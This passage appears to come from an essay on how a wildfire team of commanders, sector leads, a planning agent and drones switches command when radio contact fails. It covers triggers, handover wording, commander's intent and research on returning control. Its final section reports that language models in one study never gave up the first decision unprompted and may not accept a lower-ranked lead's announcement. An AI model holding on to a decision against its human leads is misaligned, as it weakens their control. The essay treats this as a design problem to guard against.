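| **Unexpected** | The lake is too shallow to refill from: discuss it | A helicopter appears in the drones' corridor: whoever sees it acts first |

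Only the cases in the bottom row require solving a new problem, and only the case in the bottom-right cell requires someone to solve it without consulting the others. This also explains why La Porte and Consolini could find both strict, rehearsed duties in emergencies and looser cooperation in periods that were merely busy.

Stensrud and colleagues make a similar distinction for a fighter pilot with drone wingmen, between a "planned" mode for simple, stable conditions and an "emergent" mode for complex, fast-changing ones. They also suggest choosing the coordinator partly by assigned role and partly by who is best placed to fill a gap in authority.

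It can be hard to tell when a situation has moved outside the expected range. A drone that follows its refilling procedure into a helicopter's path is still within that range by its program's criteria. Boy's account gives a good reason for switching structure, but a team also needs a sign that everyone can recognise.

### When the commander's radio goes silent

A switch needs a trigger, someone with the right to call it, a way for everybody to learn of it, and a way back. Suppose the wildfire team has added a rule to its score for losing the commander. At 19:40 the radio goes silent, and the switch runs as follows:

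1. The planning agent calls the commander twice, 30 seconds apart, and gets no answer. Two missed calls are the trigger.
2. The agent reports this to both leads. Only a lead may call the switch, and the eastern lead does so by saying "Commander lost, leads have it."
3. The western lead repeats the words. The planning agent tells every drone that arrangement 2 has replaced arrangement 1.
4. Each lead directs one side, and the lead whose side the fire is moving towards directs all drops along the road. Neither may move the launch site unless lives are at risk.
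5. When the radio works again, the commander first listens to a short report from each lead. After five minutes of unbroken contact the commander says "I have command", both leads answer, and the drones change to arrangement 3.

The numbers are needed when a commander is only partly cut off. For example, drones 1 and 2 might still receive orders from a commander who doesn't know that anything has changed. Those orders carry the number 1, so the drones refuse them and reply that arrangement 2 now applies, which informs the commander of the change. Engineers use a similar method in groups of computers, where a machine that has lost contact may still act as if it were in charge. The fire team should make one exception, as on a flight deck, and have drones obey an order to stop from anyone, whatever number the order carries.

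Who may call a switch should depend on how much harm a false alarm would do. It makes sense to let everybody call a stop, since a needless one delays the carrier by a few minutes. Fewer members should have the right to call a change of command, which can leave two people giving orders if it wasn't needed. But the commander can't be the only one with that right, because the change is needed when the commander is missing.

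Everyone also has to learn of the change. In the trauma bay, everyone can see the senior doctor step up to the bed and the resident move aside, but on a hillside the change has to be announced. FireRescue1 describes the harm done when senior officers take over without a clear transfer, for example by correcting the commander on the radio or giving orders directly to crews. Fire Engineering's *Transfer of Command* recommends a quick handover when only one engine crew and a chief are present, but notes that some incidents need a formal one.

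A team must also be able to fill the missing role. The organisation theorist Karl Weick studied the Mann Gulch fire in Montana, which killed 13 firefighters in 1949. As the flames closed in, the foreman burned a patch of grass and lay down in the ashes. He called to his crew to join him, but nobody did, and most of them died running for the ridge. Weick proposed that when a group falls apart, each member should be able to take over any vacated role and keep the whole group in mind when acting alone. Both sector leads should therefore practise the commander's job. It is much less clear what it would mean for a drone to keep the group in mind, beyond having a copy of the plan.

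### Acting on the commander's intent

Armies prepare subordinates for losing contact by giving them the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and the situation that should exist at the end, usually with a few key tasks. Subordinates who can't reach the commander, or whose orders no longer fit the circumstances, do whatever best serves the intent.

The fire commander might say, "Keep the road open until both villages are empty. We can lose the barns." If the fire then jumps the firebreak, a lead who knows this intent will send the drones to the road, while one who has only a list of drops may go on protecting the barns.

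Intent gives people a goal but doesn't settle who decides. Both leads could follow the same intent and still order drone 4 to opposite ends of the road. Intent therefore complements the rule for switching but can't replace it. It also doesn't make an army a heterarchy, because the absent commander still has the highest rank and can change the intent on returning.

Machines make this harder, because a short statement of intent works only if the listener fills the gaps sensibly. Armies check this by asking subordinates to explain how they plan to carry out the intent. Before the season, the commander could similarly test the planning agent by giving it a dozen invented situations and seeing where it would send the drones. Good answers in all twelve wouldn't guarantee a good one in a new situation, but a bad answer would be easy to discover.

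### The way back may be harder

Changing structure hurts a team's performance, and how much seems to depend on the direction of the change. In *Asymmetric adaptability*, Moon, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2004) had teams work on a simulated command-and-control task and then change how they divided it. In a functional structure, each member specialises in one kind of job, as when one lead has all the search drones and another has all the water carriers. In a divisional structure, each member handles every kind of job in one area, as the sector leads do. Teams that switched from functional to divisional performed better than teams that switched the other way.

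Differences in coordination accounted for the gap. Specialists have to coordinate because they need each other, and they can keep that habit in a structure that requires less coordination. People who have worked separately have to learn to coordinate after the change, when they are already busy. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment concerned how work was divided, not who may overrule whom.

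Hollenbeck, Ellis and colleagues (2011) examined authority more directly in *Asymmetry in structural adaptation*. They studied 93 four-person teams on a similar simulation and found that moving from decentralised to centralised decisions was harder than the reverse. In *Cutthroat cooperation*, Johnson, Hollenbeck and colleagues found a similar asymmetry with rewards, as teams had more trouble moving from competition to cooperation than the other way round. Several of the same researchers worked on all three experiments, so an independent replication would be useful.

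If this pattern holds for the fire team, giving the leads control when the radio fails should be easier than returning it to the commander afterwards. The rule for returning control would then need to be the more detailed one, but most plans have a detailed rule for giving control to the leads and a vague one for returning it.

As a rough rule, switching is worthwhile if it saves more time than the team loses to confusion. Suppose the team loses 60 seconds when it switches and 120 when it switches back, and makes each decision 20 seconds faster in between. It needs 180 / 20 = 9 decisions to make up the lost time. At one decision a minute, it should switch only if it expects the new arrangement to last longer than nine minutes. This assumes the commander can still answer, since a team with no contact has little choice but to switch.

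If an unreliable radio fails for two minutes, works for two and then fails again, a team that switches structure each time contact is lost or restored spends 180 of every 240 seconds in confusion. The fire team's rule therefore requires five minutes of unbroken contact before switching back, so the team switches only once while the radio is cutting in and out.

Some teams change structure more easily than others. The trauma doctors took the lead back many times a day, and a fellow described the change as "relatively smooth", although the fellow was the one taking over. The doctors had a great deal of practice, and their tradition made such changes normal. Practice takes time. Rochlin and colleagues followed one carrier whose training had been cut by two weeks to save money, so the crew had to finish it during a demanding exercise. They got through it, but the risks were visibly higher.

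### Getting machines to follow the switch

A machine can fail to follow a switch because it doesn't notice the trigger or because it doesn't accept the new leader.

When the trigger is silence, a drone can easily detect it by counting the seconds since the last message. It is harder to detect that messages are arriving with part of their content missing, because such failures often give no sign at the time, as Zhou and colleagues found. A team shouldn't rely on each machine to detect the trigger for itself, so the planning agent in the example tells all the drones.

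Accepting a new leader is simple for a conventional drone, whose software either lists the western lead as authorised or doesn't. Language models are less predictable, and the ones in *Who Takes the Lead?* never gave up the first decision unprompted. Developers also train many models to rank instructions by source, for example by putting the developer's above the user's. This helps against manipulation, but the ranking is fixed, so a model may not treat a change as binding if the lead announcing it holds a lower-ranked position.

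It therefore seems safer to keep the model's judgement out of this step. A small program between the planning agent and the drones can check the arrangement number on every order and block orders from anyone not currently in charge. The team can test it before the season by switching off the commander's radio during a drill, switching it back on two minutes later, and seeing whose orders the drones obey.
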